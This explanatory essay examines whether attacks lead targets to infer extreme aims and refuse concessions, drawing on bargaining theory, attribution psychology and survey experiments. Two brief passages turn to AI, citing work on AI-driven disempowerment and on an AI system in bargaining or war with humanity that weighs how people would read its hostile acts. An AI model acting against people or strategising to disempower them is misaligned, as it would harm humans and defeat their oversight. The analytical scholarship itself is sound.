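# Violence as a signal of extreme aims: when attacks unite a target instead of winning concessions

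## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Armed groups and governments sometimes use violence to bargain. They hurt an opponent, or threaten to, and offer to stop once the opponent grants a demand. Political scientists call this coercion, and they disagree about how often it works. Some argue that violence tends to undermine the bargain the attacker is seeking, because the victims conclude from the attack that the attacker wants to destroy them, whatever its stated aims.

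A group seizes thirty hostages and demands that a government free some of its prisoners. John Parachini, in the foreword to a RAND report on hostage policy, calls this the most common terrorist demand. The group could keep all thirty hostages unharmed while it waits for an answer, or it could kill ten and wait with the remaining twenty. By ordinary bargaining logic the killings should help, because they show that the group isn't bluffing and still leave the government twenty people to save. But the killings may also convince the government that the group came to kill, that the demand is a pretext, and that the remaining hostages may die even if it frees the prisoners. In that case the government will offer less, even though it fully believes the threat.

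### The argument in four steps

The best-known version comes from the political scientist Max Abrahms (2006), in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, who argued that groups which mainly attack civilians fail to win concessions because the target country misreads what they want. Spelled out, and with a last step about unity added, the argument runs:

1. The target infers from the violence that the attacker has a maximalist aim: it wants to destroy or transform the target's society, political system or population.
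2. The target therefore doubts that concessions would end the violence.
3. The target refuses to make concessions.
4. The target's members unite and fight harder.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

A target may not infer extreme aims from an attack. In openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs. terrorism*, a short essay on the same research, Abrahms argued that countries see attacks on soldiers as a protest against some policy, and give up the policy once its harms outweigh its benefits. His argument about extreme aims therefore does not cover all violence. The inference may also be correct, because some attackers do want to destroy their target and no concession would have brought peace. The interesting cases are those in which the attacker would have settled for less, and Abrahms chose case histories of that kind. He added that a mistaken belief about an attacker's aims affects the target's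 behaviour just as a true one does. He also conceded in a footnote that a group's aims can grow as it fights and wins, so a target that expects larger demands later is not necessarily mistaken.

A target can doubt an attacker's promise without inferring that the attacker wants to destroy it. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, point out that a powerful challenger can always demand more after the target has complied. The strength that makes its threats believable also makes its promises of restraint less believable. They fault Abrahms for relying entirely on a psychological bias when a perfectly rational target would have reason for distrust. Conversely, a country can be sure that its enemy hates it and still expect a truce to hold, if the enemy is too weak or too tired to break one.

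Governments also refuse concessions for other reasons. The RAND foreword lists several good reasons for a no-concessions policy, among them that freeing prisoners subverts the criminal justice system and that ransoms pay for further operations. A government with these concerns would refuse even a group whose limited aims it fully believed, so refusal alone is weak evidence for the rest of the argument. Governments also sometimes pay people they regard as murderers, because they want the hostages back.

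So no single kind of evidence will settle the matter. A survey can show that people infer extreme aims from violence, but not that any government acted on that inference. Counting failed campaigns can establish that governments refused concessions, which leaves open what anyone inferred about the attackers' aims.

### Coercion, brute force and assurance

The argument uses an older distinction between brute force and coercion, which the economist Thomas Schelling drew in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes or destroys something directly, without the target's agreement, as when an army occupies a valley or wipes out the people in it. Coercion uses threats or harm to make the target choose to give something up. Schelling remarked that forcible action works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but suffering requires a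 victim who can feel pain or has something to lose.

Unlike brute force, which succeeds when it is used, the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. This is why Schelling thought hostages represent that power "in its purest form". A kidnapping is still violent, and still successful, when the kidnapper collects a ransom and returns the victim unharmed.

The target of an attack can find it hard to tell brute force from coercion. In Schelling's example of the American campaigns against the Comanches, soldiers used brute force when they hunted Comanches down to exterminate them, and coercion when they raided villages to make them behave. The pain and loss "might have looked much the same one way as the other." The difference was the soldiers' purpose, which the villagers could not observe directly. In the account Schelling repeats, Genghis Khan began by killing the people he defeated because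 he thought they could never be friends, and only later learned to march captives in front of his army as a threat to anyone who resisted. A town in his path would have wanted to know which policy he was following. The target has to infer the attacker's aims, and the damage is the most vivid evidence it has.

The target's guess about the attacker's aims matters because a coercive threat has to come with an assurance, stated or implied, that the harm will stop if the target complies. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's second chapter, Schelling gives the example "One more step and I shoot," which deters only if the listener also believes that stopping will save him. Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. The same reasoning limits when coercion is possible. If the attacker's greatest pleasure were the victim's pain, Schelling wrote, the two would simply go on hurting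 each other, since nothing the victim could hand over would be worth more to the attacker than the hurting. A target that infers a maximalist aim believes it is in roughly this position.

Schelling distinguished deterrence, which aims to keep an opponent from starting something, from what he called compellence, which aims to make the opponent do something. Assurances are much harder to give in compellence. The deterring side demonstrates its good faith every day that the opponent stays put and nobody shoots, but the compelling side has no such record. It has to promise that if the opponent moves back a mile, it won't shoot or demand a second mile. Schelling thought that only a long history of keeping one's word could make this promise believable in advance, and noted that ordinary blackmailers have the same problem.

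Hostage-takers who want prisoners freed are trying to compel a government to act. They have to persuade it that they will let the hostages go and that they will not take more next month. Keeping thirty captives unharmed is some evidence that they will keep the first promise, but very little that they will keep the second. Killing ten of them makes both promises less believable. It also leaves fewer hostages to recover, so a deal is worth less to the government even if it draws no conclusion about the group's character. A test of whether governments infer a group's character from its violence has to separate that inference from this loss of value.

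States run into the problem too. Cebul and colleagues set two American efforts side by side. In 2002 and 2003 Saddam Hussein had little reason to give way on weapons if he thought Washington would remove him regardless. Libya's ruler, Muammar al-Gadhafi, repeatedly asked for assurances that the United States would not press for regime change, received them, and then dismantled a nascent nuclear programme. (In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against the Libyan regime, which will not have made the next such assurance easier to give.)

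### Limited and maximalist aims

A limited aim is a goal the target could grant and survive intact, such as a withdrawal from territory. Granting a maximalist aim would mean the end of the target's society, political system or people.

Abrahms drew the line more narrowly, by subject matter. A group has limited objectives if its demands concern territory, such as evicting a foreign army from a country or winning land for national self-determination. It has maximalist objectives if its demands concern ideology, either because it wants to transform the target's political system, usually into a Marxist or Islamist one, or because it wants to annihilate the country for its values. He took the distinction from research on international mediation, where scholars had long argued that land is easier to divide than beliefs. In one study he cites, Jacob Bercovitch and two colleagues found that one in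 ten Cold War disputes ended in compromise, compared with thirteen of thirty-one disputes without an ideological core. The numbers are small, and other features of Cold War disputes made them hard to settle, but the difference is in the expected direction.

By Abrahms's own count, a fifth of the objectives in his sample fit neither category of the scheme. Some groups, for example, wanted to break off relations between two countries. Others would not state their aims clearly. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian armed group, made contradictory statements about whether it meant to destroy Israel or to set up a state in the West Bank and Gaza. Abrahms also excluded campaigns that seek only prisoners or money, because he was interested in policy changes. The hostage-takers described above therefore fall outside his count, although his reasoning applies to them. The broader definition includes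 them because it depends on whether the target could grant the demand and survive.

Its own weakness is that the parties may disagree about what counts as surviving intact. Separatists may regard a request for one province as modest, while the government may see that province as the first of six to leave. Any analysis of a case therefore needs to distinguish at least three aims, namely the one the attacker states, the one it really has, and the one the target believes it has. Abrahms's argument concerns attackers whose stated and real aims are limited but whose targets come to believe otherwise.

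### Three meanings of unity

Writers who claim that attacks unite a population may mean any of three things. A rally effect is a rise in support for leaders, or in general national feeling, after an attack or crisis. Hardening means that the target becomes less willing to make concessions. Joint resistance means that formerly rival groups start working together against the attacker.

These can change independently of one another. A president whose approval jumps after a bombing can more easily win support for a compromise. Voters can demand a harsher war while blaming the government for letting the attack happen. Two rival factions can both vow never to negotiate and still refuse to share a command.

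Israeli opinion during the war in Gaza shows how divided a population can remain about concessions. Researchers at Reichman University, in *Forming and changing opinions about hostage negotiations during war*, asked Israelis about three proposed hostage deals between October 2024 and October 2025. At the start, a year after the attack that began the war, 36.1 percent of people who had voted for the governing coalition agreed with the deal on offer, against 81.0 percent of opposition voters. By October 2025 agreement among coalition voters had reached 58.9 percent and most of the gap had closed. The deals differed, so part of that shift may reflect better terms. Still, opinion converged on making a deal, which shows that growing unity does not always mean hardening against concessions.

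Rivals may also fail to resist jointly even when all of them would gain from it. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, built a game-theoretic model to study such failures. They use it to explain why parties facing a common threat have so often found it advantageous to unite, and why whoever threatens them has gained by keeping them divided. The paper focuses on the dispute between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future ones.

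### A reply to the view that terrorism pays

The argument took shape in the 2000s, when several prominent writers were claiming that terrorism works. The most influential was the political scientist Robert Pape. In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism* (2003), he collected 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and argued that they followed a plan to coerce democracies into giving up territory. He thought such attacks were increasing "largely because terrorists have learned that it pays." The lawyer Alan Dershowitz had published the best-seller *Why Terrorism Works* the year before. David Lake used a standard bargaining model of war to argue that terrorism lets a weak group increase its capabilities relative to the target's and so hold out for a better settlement.

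Abrahms later wrote in openDemocracy that he read Pape's article in a cab in the West Bank in 2004. Pape had presented the Palestinians as the leading example of terrorism that works. Outside, Israel was building its security wall through Palestinian neighbourhoods, and villagers were lamenting the death of the peace process. Abrahms wondered how other groups were doing if this was the success story. In his 2006 article, he counted the results of 28 groups and put their success rate at 7 percent, whereas Pape had credited suicide campaigns with succeeding about half the time. He explained the low rate with the theory that targets infer a group's aims from its attacks.

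A reader can accept either the count or the theory without accepting the other. Weak groups that take on strong states will usually lose, whatever anyone infers about their goals. Abrahms replied that this point concedes that terrorism seldom coerces, which is fair, but his reply doesn't show that the inference is the reason. He later tested the inference directly in an experiment on a national sample of adults. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2013) reprinted the abstract in *Cognitive Biases About Violence as a Negotiating Tactic*.

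If an AI system acted openly against people, they might also infer that its aims were extreme, even if it wanted something quite limited. A system that could foresee this reaction would have a reason not to act. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies a bargaining model of war to AI with broadly human capabilities, and expects commitment problems to be especially likely. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot make a believable promise to keep it later.

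## Theories of why violence makes a promise to stop less believable

### Reading a purpose from an effect

Abrahms took his explanation from social psychology, where Fritz Heider began in the 1940s to study how ordinary people work out one another's motives. People ascribe motives even to objects. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory* describes an experiment in which 34 people watched geometric shapes move about. All but one described a social drama, with the large triangle as a bully and the smaller shapes as a frightened pair. The experiment did not show how people decide which motive to ascribe.

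In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed correspondent inference theory, in which an observer infers an actor's goal directly from the effects of its actions. Jones's simplest example, which Abrahms repeats, is a boy who sees his mother close a door. The room becomes quieter, and the boy concludes that she wanted quiet.

He could be wrong, since she may have felt a draught. According to the summary by JoVE, a publisher of science videos, three conditions strengthen such an inference:

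- The actor acted voluntarily. If the boy's father had just told her to shut the door, the boy learns little about what she wanted.
- The act had effects that the alternatives would not have had, which Jones and Davis called noncommon effects. If she could have stopped the draught by closing a window beside her, but crossed the room to shut out the noise from the hall, quiet becomes the better guess.
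- The act was socially undesirable, so a wish to fit in does not explain it. A textbook chapter, *Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution*, gives the example of a stranger called Tess. If she shakes your hand, she may be friendly or merely polite. If she sticks out her tongue and walks away, you have learned something about her.

The hostage-takers who kill ten of their thirty captives meet all three conditions. Nobody forced them to kill. The deaths weren't needed to keep up the pressure, since they could have done that while holding all thirty unharmed. And almost everyone condemns killing captives.

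Abrahms argued that attacks on civilians have "extremely high correspondence", meaning that targets infer the attackers' goals from the effects of the attacks. Citizens die, people are afraid and lose confidence in their government's protection, the economy shrinks, and the state restricts civil liberties. In his view, the target country concludes that the group wanted these results, rather than attributing the attack to an outside condition the group was protesting against, such as an occupation or poverty.

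He set a demanding standard for any case history that would support his argument. The attacker must lack a maximalist aim and must have used terrorism, or at least have been suspected of it. The target must focus on the immediate damage and overlook the demands, infer a maximalist aim from the damage, and refuse concessions because of that inference. The last condition is the hardest to document.

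The psychological theory also doesn't fully support Abrahms's use of it. The three conditions justify a confident conclusion that the group is willing to kill civilians, but it takes a further step to conclude that the group wants to destroy their society. An observer looking strictly for noncommon effects would compare bombing a market with alternatives such as attacking an army base. Both would publicise the cause and harm the target country. Bombing the market kills civilians and spreads fear more widely, but it is also much easier because shoppers are unarmed. A weak group with a limited aim might choose the market for that reason alone.

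Jones and Davis offered their conditions as a rule for sensible inference, which requires making allowance for the situation. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, compare this to judging whether a balloon contains helium, because a balloon's rising is poor evidence of helium on a windy day. In practice people make too little allowance, a tendency psychologists call the correspondence bias. In 1967 Jones and Victor Harris showed students essays for or against the Cuban leader Fidel Castro. They told some students that the writer had chosen a side freely, and others that a debate coach had assigned it. Students who were told about the coach still inferred that the writer believed the essay to some degree, though much less than students who were told the choice was free.

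If targets follow the rule, a group with limited aims can partly correct their impression of it by showing what constrained it, but such explanations will help less if targets have the bias. Gilbert and Malone regard the bias as several phenomena that look alike, and note that psychologists have no single accepted explanation for it. Students judging an essay are also in a very different position from a cabinet judging an armed group with the help of an intelligence service, although cabinets answer to voters who have no such help.

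### The credibility paradox

Most bargaining theorists expected violence to help the attacker. Abrahms (2016), in *El terrorismo es eficaz en la teoría, pero no en la práctica*, traces their reasoning back to Schelling. A group that makes demands has every incentive to exaggerate what it will do, so the target discounts what it says. Violence is more believable because a group that was bluffing would not run the risks involved. The group loses members and money, offends third parties, and risks a reaction it cannot control. Afghan tribal leaders, for example, warned Osama bin Laden against the September 11 attacks because they could not tell how harshly the United States would retaliate. An attack also shows that the group can hurt the target. Once the target believes in the group's determination and ability, it should concede if the pain it expects exceeds what it gains by holding out.

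Abrahms accepts that violence makes the threat more believable, but argues that it can also make the promise to stop less believable. He calls this the credibility paradox. Political scientist Joseph Young's post *Extreme Ideas and Extreme Tactics?* explains that the paradox arises because people infer extreme ends from extreme methods, a tendency Abrahms named the Correspondence of Means and Ends bias. In a comment under the post, Abrahms restricted the paradox to "specified conditions".

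The paradox might explain why even very credible threats fail so often. Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, cited by Cebul and colleagues, studied 15 prominent American attempts at coercive diplomacy. They found no complete success and more failures than qualified successes, though few of the targets can have doubted American strength. This evidence is only suggestive, because a government that was going to give in easily may have done so before the dispute became prominent. In *The Art of Coercion* (2025), Reid Pauly calls the coercer's problem the "assurance dilemma".

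The argument that violence shows determination also has a weakness that supports Abrahms's view. An attack separates determined groups from bluffers only because the attacker loses something by carrying it out. A group that wants to destroy the target's society counts dead civilians as a gain, so on balance it loses less by attacking than a group that only wants a province. After an attack, the target can conclude that the group is not bluffing, but even without any psychological bias it should also think it somewhat more likely that the group wants to destroy its society.

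### The same refusal without a bias

Suppose a government faces one of two kinds of attacker and does not know which. A limited attacker stops once it gets what it demanded, while a maximalist takes the concession and attacks again. The government believes its attacker is a maximalist with probability p. Conceding is a loss of 40 to the government and continued attacks are a loss of 60, on whatever scale it uses to compare lives, territory and money.

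If the government refuses, the attacks continue and it loses 60. If it concedes, it loses 40 for certain and a further 60 with probability p. It should therefore concede only if

40 + 60p < 60, which means p < 1/3.

If p starts at 0.2, the expected loss from conceding is 52, and the government is willing to make a deal. Then the group kills civilians. If maximalists are four times as likely as limited attackers to do that, the government should update its estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence. The odds that the group is maximalist rise fourfold, from 1:4 to 1:1, so p rises to 0.5 and the expected loss from conceding now rises to 70. The government therefore rationally rejects a deal it would have accepted before the attack.

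But the government may also have learned from the attack how much the group can hurt it. If it now puts the harm from continued attacks at 100, it should concede as long as 40 + 100p is less than 100. The threshold for p rises to 0.6, and since p is 0.5, the government concedes.

| What the government believes | p | Cost of refusing | Expected cost of conceding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.2 | 60 | 52 | Concede |
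| After it, with a new view of the group's aims only | 0.5 | 60 | 70 | Refuse |
| After it, with a new view of the group's strength only | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | Concede |
| After it, with a new view of both | 0.5 | 100 | 90 | Concede |

An attack can therefore make a concession more or less likely, depending on quantities that outsiders can hardly observe. If the government puts p at 0.5, it will still deal if it expects to lose more than 80 from continued attacks. If it expects to lose 100, it will refuse once maximalists are more than six times as likely as limited attackers to attack civilians. Even when the government concedes, its suspicion of the group's aims cancels most of the extra incentive the attack created. Its gain from conceding rises from 8 before the attack to 10 afterwards, but would have risen to 40 if it had drawn no conclusion about those aims.

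The government can also learn from restraint. Suppose that each month maximalists attack civilians with probability 0.8 and limited attackers with probability 0.2. A month without an attack lowers p from 0.2 to about 0.06. The government will then concede if it expects to lose more than 42.5 from the threatened attacks. A group can therefore do well by holding back if everyone knows it is dangerous, but it may gain from an attack if nobody takes it seriously.

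The fourfold difference between maximalists and limited attackers is an assumption, and it depends partly on attackers' choices. Limited attackers who understand how targets reason have a motive to spare civilians. If they do so, an attack on civilians becomes even stronger evidence that the attacker is a maximalist. But if every weak group attacks civilians because it can reach nobody else, the difference disappears and the government can't learn anything about a group's aims from an attack. Young observes that many groups that use terrorism do hold fairly extreme positions, so raising p somewhat seems reasonable. Judging how accurate targets are requires comparing actual campaigns.

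### Promises that nobody can enforce

The government in this example doubts the promise because it is unsure what the attacker wants. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that commitment problems can remain even when each side knows what the other wants, because no higher authority can make either side keep a settlement later. Robert Powell extended the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that disputes over supposedly indivisible things are really commitment problems too. He also argued that one mechanism links several kinds of commitment problem, including preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks: power is about to shift quickly, and the side that will benefit cannot bind itself not to use its new advantage.

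A concession can itself cause such a shift. Suppose the government is certain that the attacker's aim is limited, so that p is zero. The group wants a hill that overlooks the capital, and the government would lose 40 by giving it up. From the hill, however, the group could threaten enough damage to force a second concession, and the government would lose another 40. The government refuses because it would lose 80 in total by conceding and only 60 by refusing. Even if the group sincerely intends to stop at the hill, the government knows that the group will be tempted to demand more once it is there.

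On this account, an attack makes the group's promise to stop less believable by revealing the group's strength. Cebul and colleagues found that greater power does weaken assurances. The government might still accept a deal that handed over the hill in stages or had a third country's troops hold the summit.

Powell also argued that explanations based on uncertainty often account poorly for long conflicts, because fighting ought to teach each side what it needed to know about the other. Uncertainty about whether an enemy will keep its promise to stop may be an exception. A government can learn how strong its enemy is by fighting it, but to find out whether the enemy would stop after a concession, it has to make one.

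### Enemies who seem aggressive by nature

In *Logics of War*, Alex Weisiger (2013) uses commitment problems to explain why a few wars become so much worse than the rest. By his figures, the tenth of interstate wars that were both long and intense account for 86 percent of battle deaths over the past two centuries. He calls the distrust that comes from shifting power a situational commitment problem. A dispositional commitment problem arises when leaders conclude that their opponent is aggressive by nature and undeterred by the costs of war.

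A maximalist aim rules out bargaining only if the target believes that the enemy would break any agreement as soon as it could. Believing that the enemy is hostile is not enough, because even two enemies who want exactly opposite things can save lives and money by agreeing on roughly the outcome that fighting would have brought. The worked example assumed that every maximalist would break an agreement. If some would keep to one out of fear of the consequences, an attack would do less damage to the prospects of a deal.

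Weisiger thinks that leaders have come to see enemies this way through a particular misunderstanding. A declining state attacks a rising one because it fears what the rising state will do later, and it justifies the war by that threat. The rising state knows it never had such plans, so it takes the justification for a pretext and concludes that the attacker must be aggressive by nature. From then on it refuses to negotiate with the enemy's government, even when its losses are heavy and victory is uncertain. Depending on where it thinks the aggression comes from, it may feel safe once one ruler is gone, or only once the whole society has been remade.

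In the 1860s the Paraguayan leader Francisco Solano López, fearing his country's decline, launched a war against Brazil and Argentina. The Brazilians refused to negotiate with López, whom they apparently believed to be a tyrant of unlimited ambition. Paraguay most likely lost more than half its population. Weisiger finds only three other interstate wars since 1816 in which one side held to a demand for unconditional surrender: the war against Nazi Germany, the Pacific War, and the Iran-Iraq War of the 1980s.

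Four wars are a small sample. Weisiger also holds that the leaders who judged their enemies to be irrevocably committed to aggression were wrong. This is hard to accept for those fighting Nazi Germany, which broke the Munich agreement within six months of signing it. His mechanism is still a useful addition to Abrahms's. In both accounts, the target disregards the attacker's stated reason and infers the attacker's aims from the attack. But Weisiger's target has better grounds for doing so, because it knows its own intentions and can see that the stated reason is false. It wrongly assumes that the attacker also knows the reason is false.

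### Attacks meant to wreck a bargain

Some attackers want the target to doubt a promise to stop, whereas all the accounts above assume that the attacker wants to be believed. In Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter's model, in *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002), extremists use violence to try to disrupt peace talks between a government and moderate leaders on the other side. After an attack, the government cannot tell whether the moderates were unable to prevent it or did not try. Kydd and Walter concluded that extremists are most likely to derail the talks when the government believes the moderates are strong, because it then expects them to be able to control their own side.

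In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the moderates are insincere, and that insincere moderates would let an attack go ahead 80 percent of the time. If sincere moderates are strong and fail to prevent an attack only 10 percent of the time, a single bombing raises the government's estimate that the moderates are insincere from 20 to 67 percent. If sincere moderates are weak and fail 70 percent of the time, the same bombing raises it only to 22 percent. Weak moderates are less able to enforce any agreement, but the government already knew that when it began negotiating.

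Sabotage of this kind makes it harder to count successes and failures. When extremists attack and the talks collapse, the extremists have got what they wanted, but a researcher who checks whether the government granted their stated demands would record a failure. The attack also changes the government's view of the moderates, whom it stops trusting, and not necessarily its view of the extremists, whose aims it may have known all along.

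### Other reasons to refuse

A government may also refuse for reasons unrelated to the attacker's aims or promises, the most familiar being its reputation. A commenter on Young's post pointed out that giving in after an attack may encourage other groups to try the same thing, which increases the government's loss from conceding even if this group keeps its word. In the worked example, that loss might rise from 40 to 50. The threshold for p would then fall from 1/3 to 1/6, so a government that still puts p at 0.2 now refuses. The same commenter noted that voters may punish leaders who concede after bloodshed, and that attackers sometimes reveal information that makes it easier to retaliate against them.

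Anger is another possible explanation, since an angry public may want the attackers to suffer even if a deal would leave everyone safer. *Pathways to political violence and peaceful protest in conflict-affected environments*, a London School of Economics thesis, includes studies of Syrian combatants and of protest intentions in Iraq and Lebanon in which moral outrage consistently mattered more than people's beliefs about whether their group could succeed. The thesis deals with willingness to fight and protest, so it is indirect evidence about willingness to make concessions.

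People may also object on principle to rewarding violence, even when they are calm. Someone may think certain prisoners should go free and still refuse to release them when kidnappers demand it. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* criticizes a similar attitude among policymakers, who in its account stop seeing bargaining as legitimate once they view a conflict as a struggle between good and evil.

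Researchers could separate these motives by changing one circumstance at a time and seeing who becomes willing to make a deal. If a trusted outside power guaranteed that the attacks would stop, people who had refused because they doubted the promise should accept. The guarantee should matter much less to people who had refused out of anger or on principle. A government that worries about its reputation should be more willing to concede in secret and should resist more when it faces many other challengers.

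Timing can also help distinguish anger from a changed belief about the attacker's aims, since anger should fade while the belief should last until new evidence changes it. *Long-Term Change in Conflict Attitudes*, a study of two decades of monthly polls of Jewish Israelis, similarly distinguishes short-term emotional reactions from slower, deeper changes of belief.

A group can also show its capabilities without hurting anyone, as the commenter on Young's post suggested. In 1995 Chechen separatists planted radioactive material in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park and told a television crew where to find it. Nobody died, so there was no killing to avenge or reward. If governments concede more readily after such demonstrations than after lethal attacks of similar scale, the deaths themselves must account for some of the reluctance to concede. Several explanations would still be possible, since people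 may draw different conclusions about the aims of a group that warns them and a group that kills them.

Surveys can help if they ask separately what people think the group wants, whether they expect it to keep its promise, and whether they would concede. If an attack makes people less willing to concede but doesn't change their view of the group's aims or their trust in its promise, then neither Abrahms's bias nor rational updating about the attacker explains the refusal. To tell bias from rational updating, researchers would have to tell people something about the attacker's situation, for example that the group had no way to reach soldiers. Rational observers would then become less sure that the group was maximalist, while biased ones would hardly change their minds.

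Minutes of private meetings held soon after an attack are better evidence of what a government believes than speeches are. A leader who refuses concessions to protect a reputation or win votes has good reason to tell the public that the enemy cannot be trusted, whether or not the leader believes it.

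## Survey experiments on tactics and perceived aims

In *The Credibility Paradox*, Abrahms (2013) had a national sample of American adults read a short story about a group that had captured some Americans. The group demanded the release of some of its members from prison and promised to lay down its weapons in return. In one version it did not hurt the hostages, and in the other it killed them. Abrahms asked the participants what the group wanted and whether it would keep its promise.

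According to Young, reading about the killings made people 20 percent more likely to give the group the top score for extremity, on a scale with seven points. They were also 23 percent more likely to think the group would not disarm after getting its prisoners back.

Those percentages are ambiguous because Young doesn't give the shares behind them. Suppose 40 percent of the people who read about unharmed hostages expected the group to keep its weapons. "23 percent more likely" could then mean that 49 percent of the other readers expected this, or that 63 percent did. The first would be a modest shift, while the second would turn a minority into a majority. Neither Young's post nor Abrahms's abstract gives the number of participants, so the margin of error is also unclear.

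The design isolates the effect of the killings because the demand and the promise were the same in both stories, and participants were randomly assigned to read one of them. The killings also did not lower the value of the deal, because the group was offering to disarm. They would have lowered its value if the government had been bargaining for the hostages' lives.

Young reports that Abrahms attributed the difference to a bias because the group's goal was the same in both stories, but only its stated goal was the same. Neither story gave the group an excuse, such as guards panicking during a rescue raid, so the results don't show whether readers were biased or updated their beliefs rationally. Readers who gave the group a top score for extremity may also have meant only that it was ruthless.

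### Young's objections

Young acknowledged a stake in the argument, since his own work borrows from the bargaining models that Abrahms attacked. He objected that a single experiment on Americans may show only how Americans saw terrorism after September 11, 2001. He also pointed out that many groups that use terrorism do make extreme demands.

In Abrahms's experiment, reading that a group had killed its American hostages may have changed which group people had in mind, as well as what they concluded from its conduct. Someone who reads this about an unnamed group probably pictures one from the news. *Who supports hostage recovery?* (Gilbert and Prather, 2026) cites a September 2014 poll in which 94 percent of Americans knew that the Islamic State had kidnapped and beheaded the journalist Jim Foley. No other news event in the pollsters' previous five years had reached so many people. Abrahms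 ran his experiment before Foley's murder, but his readers had other killings to remember.

Young's other objection depends on what counts as extreme. His examples include al-Qaeda, which wants a global caliphate, and Hamas, which wants all the land between the Jordan and the sea. He also lists the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, the Kurdish PKK and the Basque group ETA because each wanted its own state, but Abrahms's scheme classes national self-determination as a limited objective. Young allows one exception, the Army of God, whose members bombed and shot people to end legal abortion in the United States, a goal that about one American in five agreed with.

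Experiments of this kind cannot show whether the inference is accurate, because an invented group has no real aims. Testing accuracy requires data on actual groups, with separate measures of their aims and tactics. *Extremism and Terrorism*, a study of rebels in civil wars, measures extremism by how far a group's preferences lie from the political status quo, whatever its tactics. Talibova and Wayne (2017), in *Do the Means Match the Ends?*, expected groups with limited aims to fight by attrition, hurting a government persistently until it gives way. If they are right, a government could learn something about a group's aims from how it attacks, as well as from the fact that it attacks.

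Abrahms replied in the comments under Young's post, mostly to a reader who thought international relations scholars had long known about the bias under other names. He thanked Young for the analysis but did not address either objection.

Abrahms (2013) partly answered Young's point in a response to the political scientist Peter Krause. He wrote that terrorism lowers a group's odds of bargaining success "regardless of the nature of their demands", even after researchers control for the group's size, age and outside support. If so, extreme demands alone don't explain the failures. But researchers can only control for the demands a group announces, and the dispute is about what it wants beyond them. Abrahms also argued that laboratory experiments help rule out a selection effect, in which groups resort to terrorism when they are likely to fail anyway. Random assignment removes that problem within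 an experiment, but it can't show how much of the failure of real campaigns comes from what their targets infer.

### Violent protesters

Experiments on protest movements help address the worry about September 11, because the movements they cover are domestic and mostly unrelated to terrorism. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) gave 800 people of varied politics a scenario based on then-recent clashes between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists were violent, participants saw them as less reasonable, identified with them less and supported them less. The violence could also raise support for the white nationalists.

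Violence by the white nationalists did not change people's opinion of them because, as Stanford News (2018) explains, people already saw them as extremely unreasonable. Rational updating would produce the same pattern, because a government that is already almost sure its attacker is a maximalist learns little from another attack. An attacker with a moderate reputation has the most to lose from violence, and Abrahms's invented group, with its modest demand, was close to that case.

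Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2017), in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, found a similar loss of support across three experiments with milder provocations, including inflammatory rhetoric, blocked traffic and damaged property. Such tactics are good at attracting publicity, so activists face a trade-off between publicity and public support. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kovacheff suggests that just knowing about this trade-off could help them. Armed groups face a similar one, since an attack that publicizes a demand may also make the public less willing to grant it.

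Still, neither team asked quite the same question as Abrahms. People can find protesters unreasonable, or stop identifying with them, without changing their minds about what the protesters want. The participants were also bystanders who had not been threatened and had nothing to concede.

### Distrust without an attack

The experiment by Cebul and colleagues is a useful comparison because it contains no violence. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to advise their government in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations, but threatens "active measures" if Washington refuses. American experts take this to mean provocations against US forces in the East China Sea.

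The researchers randomly varied two facts. The first was whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region. The second was whether China, after settling an earlier dispute with Vietnam by dividing the Paracel Islands, had kept to the deal for five years or pressed Vietnam for more.

Participants then rated how likely China was to carry out its threat if the United States refused, and how likely it was to challenge American forces later even if the United States gave way. On scales from 0 to 4, Chinese superiority raised belief in the threat by about 0.45 and lowered belief in the assurance by about 0.21. A record of restraint towards Vietnam raised belief in the assurance by about 0.35 and had no clear effect on belief in the threat. It also made participants about 13 percent less willing to resist the demand.

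People can doubt a promise to stop merely because the other side is strong, even when nobody has been hurt. They also respond to evidence about its past conduct, even a single episode involving another country. Cebul and colleagues criticise Abrahms for treating a stronger threat and a weaker promise as inseparable. Their result supports this criticism, since China's record made its promise more believable without weakening its threat.

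On balance, extra power still helped China by making participants less willing to resist, because the threat's gain in credibility outweighed the assurance's loss. The experiment therefore gives no reason to assume that a more frightening opponent always wins fewer concessions. The typical participant thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for more power to make the threat more believable. The researchers suggest that the loss of trust might have mattered more for a country whose threats everyone already believed.

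### Would people make the deal?

Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, ran three studies with 1,547 Americans in all. In the first, 301 people rated their agreement that the government should never concede to terrorist demands, and explained their answers in their own words. Average agreement was 4.96 on a seven-point scale. The largest group, 43 percent, wanted the government to weigh each case. Thirty-two percent wrote that concessions would encourage more attacks or demands, and only eight people (2.7 percent) wrote that terrorists can't be trusted to keep their word.

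The categories overlap, so this is weaker evidence against the idea that distrust drives refusal than it seems. Someone who writes that "this type of thing will occur again" may mean that other groups will copy the first one, or that the first group will seek more concessions, which is a form of distrust.

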